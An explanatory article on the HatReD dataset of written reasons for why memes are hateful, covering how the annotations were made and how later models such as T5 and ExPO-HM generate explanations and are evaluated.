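# HatReD: Roy Ka-Wei Lee and colleagues on explaining why memes are hateful

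## Hateful memes and how the HatReD explanations were written

HatReD, the Hateful meme with Reasons Dataset, contains 3,304 short sentences explaining why 3,228 internet memes are hateful. Ming Shan Hee, Wen-Haw Chong and Roy Ka-Wei Lee introduced it in *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (2023), a paper in the "AI for Good" track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In this line of research, a meme is an image with a little text laid over it, and a hateful meme attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion, sex, nationality or disability.

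Software that sorted hateful memes from harmless ones existed well before 2023, but it mostly produced only a label, with little or no explanation of what the meme implied or about whom. Hee, Chong and Lee had four people write an explanation for each meme. To their knowledge, nobody had published a dataset of hateful memes with written explanations before. They also defined a new task in which a model has to write the explanation itself, and they argued that content moderators need such explanations.

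Lee is an associate professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, according to the university's page *Roy Lee*. Hee, the first author, did doctoral research there under Lee on explainable ways of moderating hateful content.

### Harmless words on a harmless picture

A meme can be insulting even when its text and image are each harmless. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the example of a caption telling someone that they smell lovely today, placed over a photograph of a skunk. The example is mean rather than hateful, and they invented it to avoid printing real hate speech. Such memes are hard for software because a program that examines only the text or only the picture will miss the insult.

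The meme becomes harmless if the skunk is replaced with a bunch of roses, or if the text is changed to a plain remark about how skunks smell. Kiela and colleagues call such near-copies "benign confounders". They made them for as many hateful memes as they could, so that a program could not succeed by learning that certain words or pictures tend to go with hate.

Besides combining text and image, understanding a hateful meme can require knowledge from outside it. The example in Hee and colleagues' paper shows Anne Frank, the Jewish girl whose diary of hiding from the Nazis made her one of the best-known victims of the Holocaust, with text that alludes to the gassing of Jews. To see why the meme is hateful, a reader has to both recognise her face and understand the allusion. Memes of this type are not rare. Kiela and colleagues found that 14% of the attacks in one portion of their data mocked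 hate crimes, including the Holocaust.

### Labels first, explanations for text only

The memes in HatReD come from the Hateful Memes dataset, which Kiela and colleagues built at Facebook. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and filtered these down to 162,000 memes, then to about 46,000 candidates. The researchers had no licence to publish the originals, so annotators rebuilt each meme by placing its text on a similar stock photograph from Getty Images. They dropped a meme if no photograph preserved its meaning. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, and the annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each.

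Each of those memes is labelled either hateful or not hateful. The labels follow a written definition, which describes an attack as violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. Mocking a hate crime also counts. The definition has exceptions that take some thought to apply. For example, attacking a terrorist organisation is not hateful, but equating that organisation with a whole ethnic group is. Three annotators rated each meme, and experts settled serious disagreements. Even so, trained people sometimes dispute the labels that HatReD sets out to explain. Kiela and colleagues gave the test portion to a new set of trained annotators, who matched the official label only 84.7% of the time.

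Mathias, Nie and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes*, added detail to the bare verdict. Professional moderators went back over the hateful memes and marked which protected category each one attacked (religion, race, sex, nationality or disability) and how. For the "how" they had seven attack types:

- dehumanising a group, that is, presenting it as subhuman
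- claiming that it is inferior
- inciting violence against it
- mocking it
- expressing contempt for it
- using slurs
- advocating its exclusion from society

The moderators agreed reasonably well for material like this. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly, was 0.77 for the category and 0.66 for the attack type.

These labels are useful, and HatReD's annotators relied on them heavily, but they don't explain why a meme is hateful. The Anne Frank meme would at best be labeled something like "religion, mocking", which leaves out both the specific religious group it attacks and the Holocaust. Hee and colleagues make the same criticism of fine-grained labels in general, which they say give the general characteristic but not the specific social target. In 2022 the three of them had tried a method for examining how trained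 classifiers connect slurs in a meme's text with parts of its image, but they judged that this also failed to provide sufficiently informative reasons.

Written explanations already existed for text without images. For *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers read 44,671 social media posts and, wherever a post targeted a group, name the group and write down the stereotype behind the post. Their opening example is the remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which most listeners take to imply that women are less qualified. The annotation records that implication. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) extended the idea beyond stereotypes to hate speech expressed indirectly, through irony, veiled threats or coded language. Most of their material came from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups, and two annotators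 supplied a target group and an implied statement for each of 6,346 tweets.

Both projects used a fixed sentence frame for the implied statement, roughly "this group is such-and-such" or "this group does such-and-such". HatReD adopts the idea of a frame but changes what goes into it.

### Writing a reason, step by step

Hee and colleagues recruited four native English speakers and trained them. For every meme, the annotator saw four things:

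- the meme itself
- the social category it attacks, from the labels of Mathias and colleagues
- the type of attack, from the same labels
- a list of "web entities", meaning names and topics that Google's Web Detect service associates with the image

The web entities were meant to help with cultural knowledge. For the Anne Frank meme, they include her name, "Madame Tussauds", "Berlin", "London", "Wax sculpture" and "Museum". The meme was rebuilt with a licensed stock photograph, which apparently shows a wax figure. The list gives annotators who don't recognize the face a name to start from, but most of the entities relate to the museum, and none refers to the Holocaust.

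Lee and colleagues encouraged the four annotators to look up unfamiliar entities in Wikipedia and unfamiliar slurs in Hatebase, an online dictionary of hateful terms. They expected the annotators to improve as they went along, since the same symbols and prejudices come up often.

Then came the writing. A reason had to cover every hateful implication in the meme, express the implication accurately, and be fluent and grammatical. To keep four writers consistent, the authors also required one of two templates:

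- a verb, then the target, then a predicate that spells out the hateful implication
- the words "use of derogatory terms against", then the target, then such a predicate

The explanation for the Anne Frank meme uses the verb template. The annotator starts with the general category and narrows it to a social target, Jews, then chooses a verb for what the meme does to that target, "disrespects". To write the predicate, the annotator uses what they looked up to connect the girl's name with the Holocaust and the Holocaust with the caption. The finished reason is "Disrespects the jews by downplaying the burning of jews during the holocaust".

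The annotator wrote about burning, whereas Lee and colleagues say in the text of their paper that the meme refers to gas poisoning. Anyone reading the annotator's reason would still understand why the meme is hateful. But the mismatch, in the paper's showcase example, shows that a reason is one person's wording of an implication, and that someone else's wording could be just as accurate or slightly more so.

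The template also changes the point of view compared with the earlier text datasets. An implied statement in the style of Sap and colleagues repeats the prejudice as a claim about the group ("women are less qualified"), so the reader has to remember that the annotator does not endorse it. A HatReD reason instead describes from the outside what the meme does to the group. The explanations in a more recent dataset, from *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026), consist of only a verb and an object, as in "mock a religious group", and average about 32 characters. This format is easy to keep consistent, but it leaves no room for details such as the reference to the Holocaust in the example above. HatReD's reasons average 13.62 words, and the predicate contains most of the explanation.

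Before writing the explanations, the four annotators each practised on 80 memes, in four trial rounds of 20. The researchers also set rules to protect the annotators. If the work was split evenly, each annotator had to study about 800 hateful memes closely enough to explain them.

HatReD's annotators received each meme already labelled as hateful, along with its category and attack type, and wrote a sentence to fit. This makes good sense if the aim is a large set of consistent explanations, and it probably raised the average quality of the reasons. But each reason justifies somebody else's judgement, so where the original label is doubtful, the reason is doubtful too, and readers cannot tell this from the reason alone.

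### What the dataset contains

The 54 social targets and 3,304 reasons are spread unevenly over the five categories.

| Category | Social targets | Reasons | Share of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 8 | 1,188 | 36% |
| Race | 7 | 884 | 27% |
| Sex | 3 | 673 | 20% |
| Nationality | 34 | 328 | 10% |
| Disability | 2 | 231 | 7% |

Nationalities make up well over half of the targets in HatReD but only a tenth of the reasons. The average national group has fewer than ten reasons, compared with almost 150 for the average religious group. HatReD therefore usually offers very little data for studying hatred of a particular nationality.

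Since there are only 76 more reasons than memes, at least 3,152 of the memes (about 98%) have exactly one reason. This is slightly at odds with the instruction to cover every hateful implication. The training and development portions from which HatReD draws its memes contain 3,253 hateful memes, which carry 3,689 category labels according to Mathias and colleagues, so many memes attack people on more than one ground. Some reasons may cover two grounds in a single sentence, for example by naming the women of a particular religion, while others presumably describe only the main attack. In the earlier design, ElSherief and colleagues had two people annotate each tweet, so one could compare their sentences to see how much the wording, or the whole interpretation, depended on the writer. That comparison isn't possible for memes with only one reason.

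Hee and colleagues instead checked quality by having annotators rate the reasons for 1,200 memes from 1 to 5 on fluency (grammar) and relevance (how accurately the reason reflects the implied hate). The reasons averaged 4.97 for fluency and 4.81 for relevance, and the relevance ratings were unanimous in 81.2% of cases.

The fluency score is believable but not very informative, because native speakers filling in a template of a dozen words or so have few chances to go wrong. The relevance score matters much more, but the annotators rated one another's explanations. All four had the same training and worked with the same templates and kinds of hints, so a high score shows that they had come to agree on what a good reason looks like, not that an outsider, a working moderator or a member of the group under attack would agree. The 81.2% agreement is a raw percentage. Unlike the alpha that Mathias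 and colleagues report for their labels, it doesn't correct for chance agreement, which is common when nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5. None of this suggests that the reasons are bad.

The public repository, Social-AI-Studio's *HatReD*, contains the annotated social targets and reasons but not the memes. Anyone who wants to train a model has to combine these annotations with Facebook's original files. Facebook AI, in *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), restricted those files to researchers who accept its terms of use, to prevent misuse. Leaving out the memes keeps 3,228 hateful images out of general circulation but makes HatReD useless on its own.

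Every meme in HatReD is hateful. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use its explanations as their human reference three years later, in *Learn Before You Judge*. They count 2,982 hateful memes for training, 246 for testing, and no harmless ones. The benign confounders, a clever part of Facebook's dataset, therefore have no explanations. This seems a pity, because a sentence on why the skunk makes the compliment an insult would be more useful next to one on why the roses do not. A model trained only on HatReD also gets no examples in which the right answer is that the meme is harmless.

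HatReD also leaves out the posts in which people share memes. Xing and colleagues list its source as synthetic because its memes were rebuilt on stock photographs. They collected their own 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo, along with the posts they appeared in. One of their examples is a meme that looks normal alone but becomes hateful when read with the post above it, a case HatReD cannot represent. Lee said at a talk in May 2026 that fuller context may improve interpretation but makes annotation more expensive and complex, according to Hong Kong Baptist University's *CMCR Event Recap* (2026).

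## Training models to write the explanation

In the task that Hee, Chong and Lee built on HatReD, a model receives a meme that a moderator or classifier has already flagged as hateful and writes the reason. This is called post-hoc explanation. The model takes no part in the flagging and cannot reject the flag, so if a harmless meme were flagged by mistake, the model would most likely still write that it is hateful.

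### The objective

The models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts a model so that the tokens of the human-written reason become as probable as possible. The objective in *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* is:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p_\theta\left(r^i_j \mid x^i_T,\; x^i_V,\; r^i_1, \dots, r^i_{j-1}\right)$$

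- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes.
- $N$ is the number of memes, and $i$ picks out one of them.
- $r^i_j$ is token number $j$ in the human reason for meme $i$, and $\ell$ is the length to which the researchers pad every reason.
- $x^i_T$ is the text on the meme, and $x^i_V$ is the information taken from its image.

The model predicts each token from the terms to the right of the bar, which are the meme and the earlier tokens of the reason. The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute and is maximized by the same model parameters.

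In an example with invented probabilities, the reason is shortened to three tokens, "mocks the women". Before training, the model gives "mocks" a probability of 0.5, then "the" 0.8, then "women" 0.25. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which add up to −2.30, so the whole reason has a probability of 0.10. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the sum rises to −1.31 and the probability of the whole reason to 0.27, mostly because of the gain on "women", the token that names the target.

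The objective does not account for synonyms. If the model had put most of its probability on "ridicules", which would work just as well, training would still push it towards "mocks". The formula also gives the social target no more weight than the word "the".

When a trained model explains a new meme, it has no human-written explanation to continue, so it continues from the words it has already generated. If it names the wrong group early on, the rest of the sentence follows from that mistake. Hee and colleagues generated candidates with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and with beam search, which keeps several partial sentences at once. They then chose the candidate with the highest overall score.

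### A caption in place of the picture

The researchers fine-tuned six models, all of them pairing an encoder, which turns the input into numbers, with a decoder, which writes the sentence. Three were text-only: T5, and the encoder RoBERTa joined to either GPT-2 or a second RoBERTa as decoder. These models never received the image. They read a description that other programs had assembled:

- a one-line caption from the captioning program ClipCap
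- web entities from Google's service, the same type of hint that the human annotators had
- guesses about the demographics of the people shown, from a classifier called FairFace

The other three were vision-language models: VL-T5, VisualBERT joined to GPT-2, and VisualBERT joined to RoBERTa. The program Detectron2 located objects in the image and passed the regions and their positions to these models.

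Going by the paper's description, only the text-only models received the web entities, so they had more cultural knowledge but less visual information than the vision-language models. For a meme like the one about Anne Frank, a text-only model would get her name, while a vision-language model would get image regions showing a girl and would have to recognise her face.

Hee and colleagues trained each model ten times on the 2,982 training memes, using a different random seed each time, and averaged its automatic scores on the 246 test memes across the runs.

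### How the six models did

The automatic scores compare a generated reason with the human-written one. BLEU is based on the share of words and short word sequences in the generated sentence that also occur in the human-written one, with a penalty for sentences that are too short. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appear in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is usually twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the two sentences.

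BERTScore compares the meaning of two sentences instead of their spelling. It represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, and matches words across the sentences by how similar their lists are. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, note that raw scores fall in a narrow range and are hard to interpret. They offer a rescaled version, $(R - b)/(1 - b)$, where $R$ is the raw score and $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. Two unrelated sentences would get a rescaled score of about 0. The HatReD scores look rescaled.

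Hee and colleagues also combine BLEU and ROUGE-L into a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. T5's BLEU of 0.190 and ROUGE-L of 0.392 give 2 × 0.190 × 0.392 / (0.190 + 0.392) = 0.256, the best of the six. Human evaluators then read the reasons in scrambled order and rated them from 1 to 5 for fluency and relevance.

| Model | Input | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore F1 | Fluency | Relevance |
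|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | text only | 0.190 | 0.392 | 0.479 | 4.63 | 3.11 |
| RoBERTa + RoBERTa | text only | 0.177 | 0.389 | 0.480 | 4.87 | 2.72 |
| RoBERTa + GPT-2 | text only | 0.068 | 0.222 | 0.218 | 4.67 | 2.68 |
| VisualBERT + RoBERTa | image regions | 0.179 | 0.391 | 0.474 | 4.34 | 2.93 |
| VL-T5 | image regions | 0.180 | 0.378 | 0.446 | 4.63 | 2.60 |
| VisualBERT + GPT-2 | image regions | 0.065 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 4.87 | 2.28 |
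| Human-written reasons | | | | | 4.94 | 4.35 |

All six models write fluently, but their explanations are much less relevant than the human ones. T5 scored highest on relevance, at 3.11, compared with 4.35 for the human writers. The annotators rated one another's reasons higher, at 4.81. The two ratings of human reasons cover different samples of memes, but 4.35 is probably the better guide to how convincing those reasons are, because it came from evaluators who saw human and machine sentences mixed together.

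T5 explained memes best even though it never received the image. Hee and colleagues attribute this to T5 having roughly three times as many parameters as the other models and 40 times as much training data. If they are right, T5's lead is weak evidence about whether seeing the image helps. A better test is to keep the same decoder and change only the encoder. Replacing the text-only encoder with VisualBERT raises relevance from 2.72 to 2.93 when the decoder is RoBERTa but lowers it from 2.68 to 2.28 when the decoder is GPT-2, so these results don't settle the question.

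### Misogynous memes from another collection

The two strongest models, T5 and VisualBERT + RoBERTa, also explained 50 randomly chosen memes from MAMI, a separate collection of misogynous memes that neither had trained on. MAMI has no written explanations to compare against, so only human raters judged the models' output. T5 averaged 4.54 for fluency and 1.85 for relevance, and VisualBERT + RoBERTa averaged 3.99 and 2.04. A relevance rating of 1 means the explanation misrepresents the meme.

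Hee and colleagues take some encouragement from the 20% of memes that received highly relevant reasons (rated 4 or 5), which they think shows that models trained on HatReD might be able to explain other kinds of memes. That seems generous, because by their own account the models did well on memes with anti-feminist or patriarchal messages, such as jokes that women belong in the kitchen. About 26% of the HatReD memes that target women carry messages of this sort, so the models may just have seen similar jokes in training. On less familiar memes, they made things up. T5 wrote that one meme mocked transgender women as only good for sex, although nothing in the text or image referred to them.

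### The "face of terrorism" meme

One failure in the HatReD test set helps show how such inventions come about. The meme pairs a portrait of an older white man with text about the face of terrorism. The human annotator read it as ridiculing white people as terrorists, with reference to mass shootings in the United States. T5 generated "vilifies the muslim by suggesting that they are terrorists". VisualBERT + RoBERTa generated the same sentence about immigrants.

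T5's input contained the caption "portrait of a senior man". Hee and colleagues suspected that the missing detail was the man's race, so they added "white" by hand and reran the model, which then wrote "vilifies the white by suggesting that they are terrorists". They also applied Integrated Gradients, a method for estimating how much each input word contributed to the output. With the corrected caption, the model relied more on "face", "terrorism", "senior", "white" and "man".

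The experiment is good evidence that the caption left out information T5 needed. A text-only model's explanation of an image is limited by the description it gets, and automatic captions don't usually mention race. It is a little puzzling that FairFace, which was included to supply demographic details, did not make up for this, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The paper attributes T5's error to a missing cue, which doesn't explain why T5 wrote about Muslims in particular. The link between terrorism and Muslims presumably came from training, either from HatReD, where religion is the largest category, or from the web text T5 had learned from earlier. When a meme doesn't make the target clear, the model names a group that often appeared as the target in its training data. VisualBERT + RoBERTa received regions of the image and still named immigrants, so access to the image isn't enough to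 prevent the error. Hee and colleagues suggest that this model either failed to connect the text with the image or missed that the man is white.

A reader would have trouble catching this mistake from the sentence alone, because it is fluent and names a group that hateful memes often attack. Correcting the caption fixed the target, but the new sentence still lacks the point about mass shootings. This is only one meme and one edit, so it shows a way the model can fail but not how often it does.

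### A fuller description of the image

In *MemHateCaptioning*, Sood, Anaissi and colleagues (2025) tried the obvious remedy of describing the image in more detail. They kept the ClipCap caption, the web entities and T5, which writes the explanations, and added answers from BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures. They asked BLIP six questions about topics such as race, religion, country, disability and animals, each with the instruction to think step by step.

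On the same task, averaged over five seeds, the system scored 0.212 on BLEU against 0.190 for the original T5, and 0.401 on ROUGE-L against 0.392. Its BERTScore F1 was slightly lower, at 0.474 against 0.479. The BLEU gain is about 12% by these raw scores, though the paper gives 7%. These differences are small, and since Hee and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.03 for their own results, the ROUGE-L gain of 0.009 could easily be noise.

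Sood and colleagues offer selected examples instead of systematic human ratings, and the results are mixed. For a meme that depicts Russians as pigs, their system identified the insult correctly, while T5 wrote that the meme called them slaves. For a meme about eating cats, both systems named the Chinese as the target, although the picture includes North Korea's leader and the human annotator had written "asians". For a meme suggesting that white people should be killed, the system identified the right group but reversed its role, explaining the meme as calling white people murderers. More detail about who is in the picture can help a model name the target, but it doesn't supply the meme's message about that target.

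### What shared words can and cannot show

Whether a gain of 0.02 in BLEU matters depends on what BLEU measures here. HatReD's reasons follow two sentence templates. Neither paper includes an estimate of how this affects the scores, but a few small calculations give a rough one.

For the "face of terrorism" meme, the human reason has 20 words and T5's wrong answer has nine. The longest series of words they share in order is "the", "by", "that", "are", so ROUGE-L is 2 × 4 / (20 + 9), or 0.28. All four words are grammatical filler. The corrected answer, which names the right group, also scores 0.28, because "white" and "whites" are not an exact match. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores word endings would give the corrected answer 0.34.

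An explanation that names the wrong target can score even higher if the annotator happens to phrase things as the model does. If the human reason had been identical to T5's corrected sentence, the sentence that named Muslims as the target would have matched it in eight words out of nine and scored 0.89 out of 1.

In the example of the Russians, the human reason is "dehumanizes the russians as pigs". The better explanation ("insults the russians by calling them pigs") gets a ROUGE-L of 0.50 and the worse one, about slaves, gets 0.29. Averaged over many memes, such differences should give some indication of how good a model's explanations are. But a good part of any score will reflect whether the model has picked up the house style.

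The results for the GPT-2 decoders fit this reading. RoBERTa + GPT-2 has a BLEU of 0.068, well under half that of VL-T5, yet human evaluators rated its reasons slightly more relevant (2.68 against 2.60). Its BERTScore precision is only 0.112 while its recall is 0.327, as one would expect from sentences that contain some of the right material along with a lot of other material. It seems to have learned the content about as well as VL-T5 but the format badly. Four models have nearly the same BLEU, between 0.177 and 0.190, but their relevance ratings range from 2.60 to 3.11.

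It would have helped if Hee and colleagues had reported two baseline scores, one for a single template sentence used for every meme and one for a second human writer. The human score cannot be calculated from the dataset because nearly all the memes have only one written reason, so it is unclear whether a ROUGE-L of 0.39 is far from what a competent person would get.

Rizwan, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *PEST*, trained PaliGemma, a much newer vision-language model with three billion parameters, on HatReD and 5,388 new explanations of harmless memes. On HatReD's 246 test memes, its ROUGE-L was 0.378, just below T5's result from 2023. Its BERTScore of 0.908 is almost certainly a raw score, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.479, which was rescaled. If randomly paired sentences averaged 0.83, for instance, 0.908 would rescale to 0.46. Perhaps PaliGemma is no better than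 T5 at explaining memes, but it seems at least as likely that these scores no longer reflect improvement.

Rizwan and colleagues also had six researchers write explanations for 983 memes from Facebook's collection, following HatReD's instructions. They retrained the HatReD approach on the extended data and compared its output with the new explanations. ROUGE-L was only 0.126. A separate measure of similarity in meaning was also low, at 0.417, which suggests that differences in wording don't fully explain the poor match. About half of these memes are harmless, so the test differs from HatReD's, but a ROUGE-L near 0.39 still appears to depend heavily on testing against sentences by the same four writers who supplied the training data.

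Poor explanations can also overlap heavily with the references. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to explain a classifier's decisions on Facebook's memes, using reference explanations from GPT-4o that they checked by hand. Its output scored 0.45 on the strict version of BLEU, which counts four-word sequences, and 0.95 on BERTScore. But two annotators gave it an average of 2.10 out of 5 for how well it justified the classifier's decisions. In one case the model wrote "not offensive because not offensive", which was closer to the reference than a rival explanation that gave a reason. These references are different from HatReD's but similarly formulaic.

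Human ratings avoid the problem, but they require paying people to look at hateful memes for every new model. *ExPO-HM* (2025) instead uses a large language model to judge how well an explanation agrees with the human-written reason.

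## Models that explain first and then judge

A post-hoc explanation comes too late to affect the verdict, and readers cannot tell whether the classifier relied on anything the explanation mentions. Several research groups have since built "explain-then-detect" systems, in which a model explains the meme first and the verdict depends at least partly on that explanation.

### An interpretation as extra input

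Two of HatReD's three authors built IntMeme, a system that explains a meme before judging whether it is hateful. In *Demystifying Hateful Content*, Hee and Lee (2025) gave a general-purpose multimodal model (one that accepts images as well as text) the words on a meme and a caption that the same model had written. They asked it for three sentences on the meme's message and any bias in it. They did not fine-tune the model or tell it whether the meme was hateful.

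Two smaller models then turn the material into vectors, or lists of numbers: RoBERTa encodes the interpretation and FLAVA encodes the meme itself. A final layer combines them:

$$O = \sigma\left(W^{T}[M, I] + b\right)$$

$M$ is the vector for the meme and $I$ the vector for the interpretation. The square brackets show that the two are joined end to end, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The output $O$ has one score for "hateful" and one for "not hateful".

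Hee and Lee also tested each input alone. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs, using interpretations from the model mPLUG-Owl. AUROC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. HarMeme is a collection of memes about COVID-19.

| Input to the classifier | Hateful Memes | MAMI | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation only | 77.3 | 77.6 | 88.7 |
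| Meme only | 78.5 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| Both | 81.5 | 81.9 | 89.4 |

The interpretation alone is almost as useful as the meme, and adding it to the meme helps a little. On the Hateful Memes dataset, accuracy rises only from 70.3% to 71.5%, which is within the variation between runs.

Because the classifier also receives the meme as input, it can label the meme correctly even when the interpretation is wrong. In one of Hee and Lee's examples, a meme calls a crowd with rainbow flags mentally ill. The interpretation described it as being about people with mental illness and so missed the insult, but IntMeme still labelled the meme hateful. The researchers then used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, and found that "mentally" and "ill" contributed a great deal. They count this in favour of explainability. It seems at least as much a warning, because a moderator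 who read the interpretation would misunderstand whom the meme attacks. When three students rated the interpretations of 150 hateful memes, 66 interpretations averaged 3 or lower out of 5 for accuracy.

### What explaining first costs

Later systems replace the separate classifier with a single model that writes an explanation and then answers yes or no on whether the meme is hateful, based on both the meme and the explanation. Under ordinary fine-tuning, verdicts got worse when the model explained first, though one might expect them to improve.

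Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model, once on labels alone and once on explanations followed by labels. On the Hateful Memes test set, the label-only version reached an F1 of 75.2 and the version that explained first reached 70.9. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged memes that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful memes that the model flags), and the researchers average it over the hateful and harmless classes. The version that explained first also scored about four points lower on MAMI, but only one point lower on PrideMM, a collection of memes on LGBTQ+ themes.

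*ExPO-HM* contains a similar comparison, in which a Qwen model with three billion parameters fell from 71.9 to 62.3 and the seven-billion version fell only from 75.0 to 74.5. This is a less direct test of training on explanations, because the models were fine-tuned to give only labels and produced explanations only at test time.

Explaining first can improve accuracy. In *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. Four became more accurate when they reasoned first, mainly because they missed fewer hateful memes. One of the four, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rose from 71.3% to 74.1%. But all six models' explanations became less similar to the human-checked references, as measured by BERTScore.

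One plausible account is that fine-tuning on labels teaches a model cues that work well when it answers immediately, and a weak explanation then leads it away from them. *ExPO-HM* describes a case that fits this account, in which a model trained with standard reinforcement learning explained a joke comparing a wheelchair user to a vegetable as innocent wordplay and then judged it harmless, consistent with its explanation.

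### A policy manual, then practice

Jingbiao Mei and colleagues, who developed the ExPO-HM system, blame the poor results on two problems. The explanations often fail to identify the right target or type of attack, and a reward for a correct yes-or-no answer gives the model too little information about where its reasoning went wrong. They point out that human moderators learn their job by studying a manual, not from memes marked yes or no.

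ExPO-HM first fine-tunes a model on a short policy manual. The manual lists the protected categories and attack types from the Mathias labels with a one-line definition of each, such as "Belittling or making jokes about a group" for mocking. The model is trained to pick the ones that apply to a meme, or to answer "benign". The training data at this stage includes no written explanations.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question about a meme, each with an explanation and a verdict. An answer earns one point for following the required format and up to one more for a correct verdict. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's reward $r_g$ with those of the whole group of $G$ answers:

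$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_g$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. For example, if one of four answers gets the verdict right and scores 2 while the others score 1, the right answer has an $A_g$ of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. But if all four get the verdict right, they all score 2 and every $A_g$ is zero, so the model learns nothing about which explanation was better.

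Questions with more possible answers make such ties less likely. In the first half of this stage, the model must identify which group a meme attacks or how it does so, and it can earn partial credit. In the second half, yes-or-no questions make up half of the material. The model's later answers to yes-or-no questions averaged 52 tokens, compared with 28 after standard reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding certainty

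ExPO-HM also pays a bonus that depends on how certain the model is of its verdict after writing its explanation. The measure is called conditional decision entropy:

$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_{d} p(d \mid e, x)\,\log p(d \mid e, x)$$

Here $x$ is the meme with the question, $e$ is the explanation, and $p(d \mid e, x)$ is the probability the model gives to verdict $d$. If the model gives one answer a probability of 95% after an explanation, the entropy is −(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05), or about 0.20. If it gives each answer 50%, the entropy is about 0.69, the highest value possible with two answers.

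Entropy is the same whichever answer the model favours. A model that is 95% sure a hateful meme is harmless also scores 0.20. During training, the bonus therefore takes the correct label into account:

- A correct verdict earns 0.2 if the entropy is 0.1 or less. The bonus shrinks to nothing as the entropy rises to 0.5.
- A wrong verdict earns 0.2 if the entropy is 0.5 or more. The bonus shrinks as the model becomes more certain, and at an entropy of 0.1 or less it turns into a penalty of 0.05.

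At 95% certainty, a correct verdict scores 0.15 and a wrong one still scores 0.05. With natural logarithms, a wrong verdict brings a penalty only if the model is at least 98% certain.

A new meme has no label, so a user can judge a verdict only by the model's certainty. On the validation memes, ExPO-HM's average entropy was 0.019 for correct verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones. An entropy of 0.048 corresponds to about 99% certainty, so the model was nearly as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, though Mei and colleagues call the separation clear. This is still better than standard reinforcement learning, which left the model slightly more certain when it was wrong. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's certainty and its accuracy, also fell from 0.22 to 0.16.

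The researchers also treat low entropy as a sign of good reasoning, because it goes with higher ratings from an LLM judge (a correlation of −0.78 over 60 results). But each result is an average for a whole model, so the correlation doesn't show that the more certain of two verdicts has the better explanation. Better-trained models may well be both more certain and better at explaining. An explanation that merely repeated "this meme is hateful" would presumably make the model very certain but give a moderator no information.

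### Scores against HatReD's reasons

The LLM judge in *ExPO-HM* is GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It compares the tested model's explanation and verdict with the HatReD reason and scores their agreement from 0 to 10. A 5 or 6 means the explanation captures some key points, and a 7 or 8 means it captures most of them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. From the third row onwards, each row adds one ingredient to the row above.

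| Training | F1, hateful or not | LLM judge, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 5.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 5.2 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 5.6 |
| With fine-grained questions first | 78.4 | 5.8 |
| With the entropy bonus (full ExPO-HM) | 81.1 | 6.2 |

RA-HMD, the best earlier system that gives its verdict directly, had an F1 of 80.2. ExPO-HM scored less than a point higher, so it explains first without losing accuracy.

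Human raters also preferred ExPO-HM's explanations, giving them an average of 2.2 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.6 for standard reinforcement learning. A 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits, and a 3 means that light edits would be enough, so the typical ExPO-HM explanation still needs considerable editing.

The explanation scores may also be slightly inflated. HatReD's test reasons are for memes in the "dev_seen" split of the Hateful Memes dataset, which Mei and colleagues also used as their validation set to choose the settings for the entropy bonus. The F1 scores don't have this problem because they come from a separate test set of 1,000 memes.

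Mei and colleagues also tried using HatReD's own reasons in the first stage of training instead of the policy manual. After the same reinforcement learning, the F1 was 79.2 instead of 81.1. The judge's rating was 5.7 instead of 6.2, so the model trained on HatReD's training reasons matched the test reasons less well than the one trained on the manual's definitions. The researchers attribute this to the reasons being "off-policy", meaning that they differ from what the model would write itself.

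Lee and colleagues had warned about using HatReD to train detectors, and one good reason for caution is that it contains no harmless memes. The *ExPO-HM* results do not show that the written reasons do harm when they are only one part of the training. Starting with them worked much better than skipping the first stage, which gave an F1 of 73.3, and about as well as starting with fine-grained labels without definitions, which gave 78.9. But for building a detector, the policy manual worked better and needs no written reason for each meme.

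### Learning the background separately

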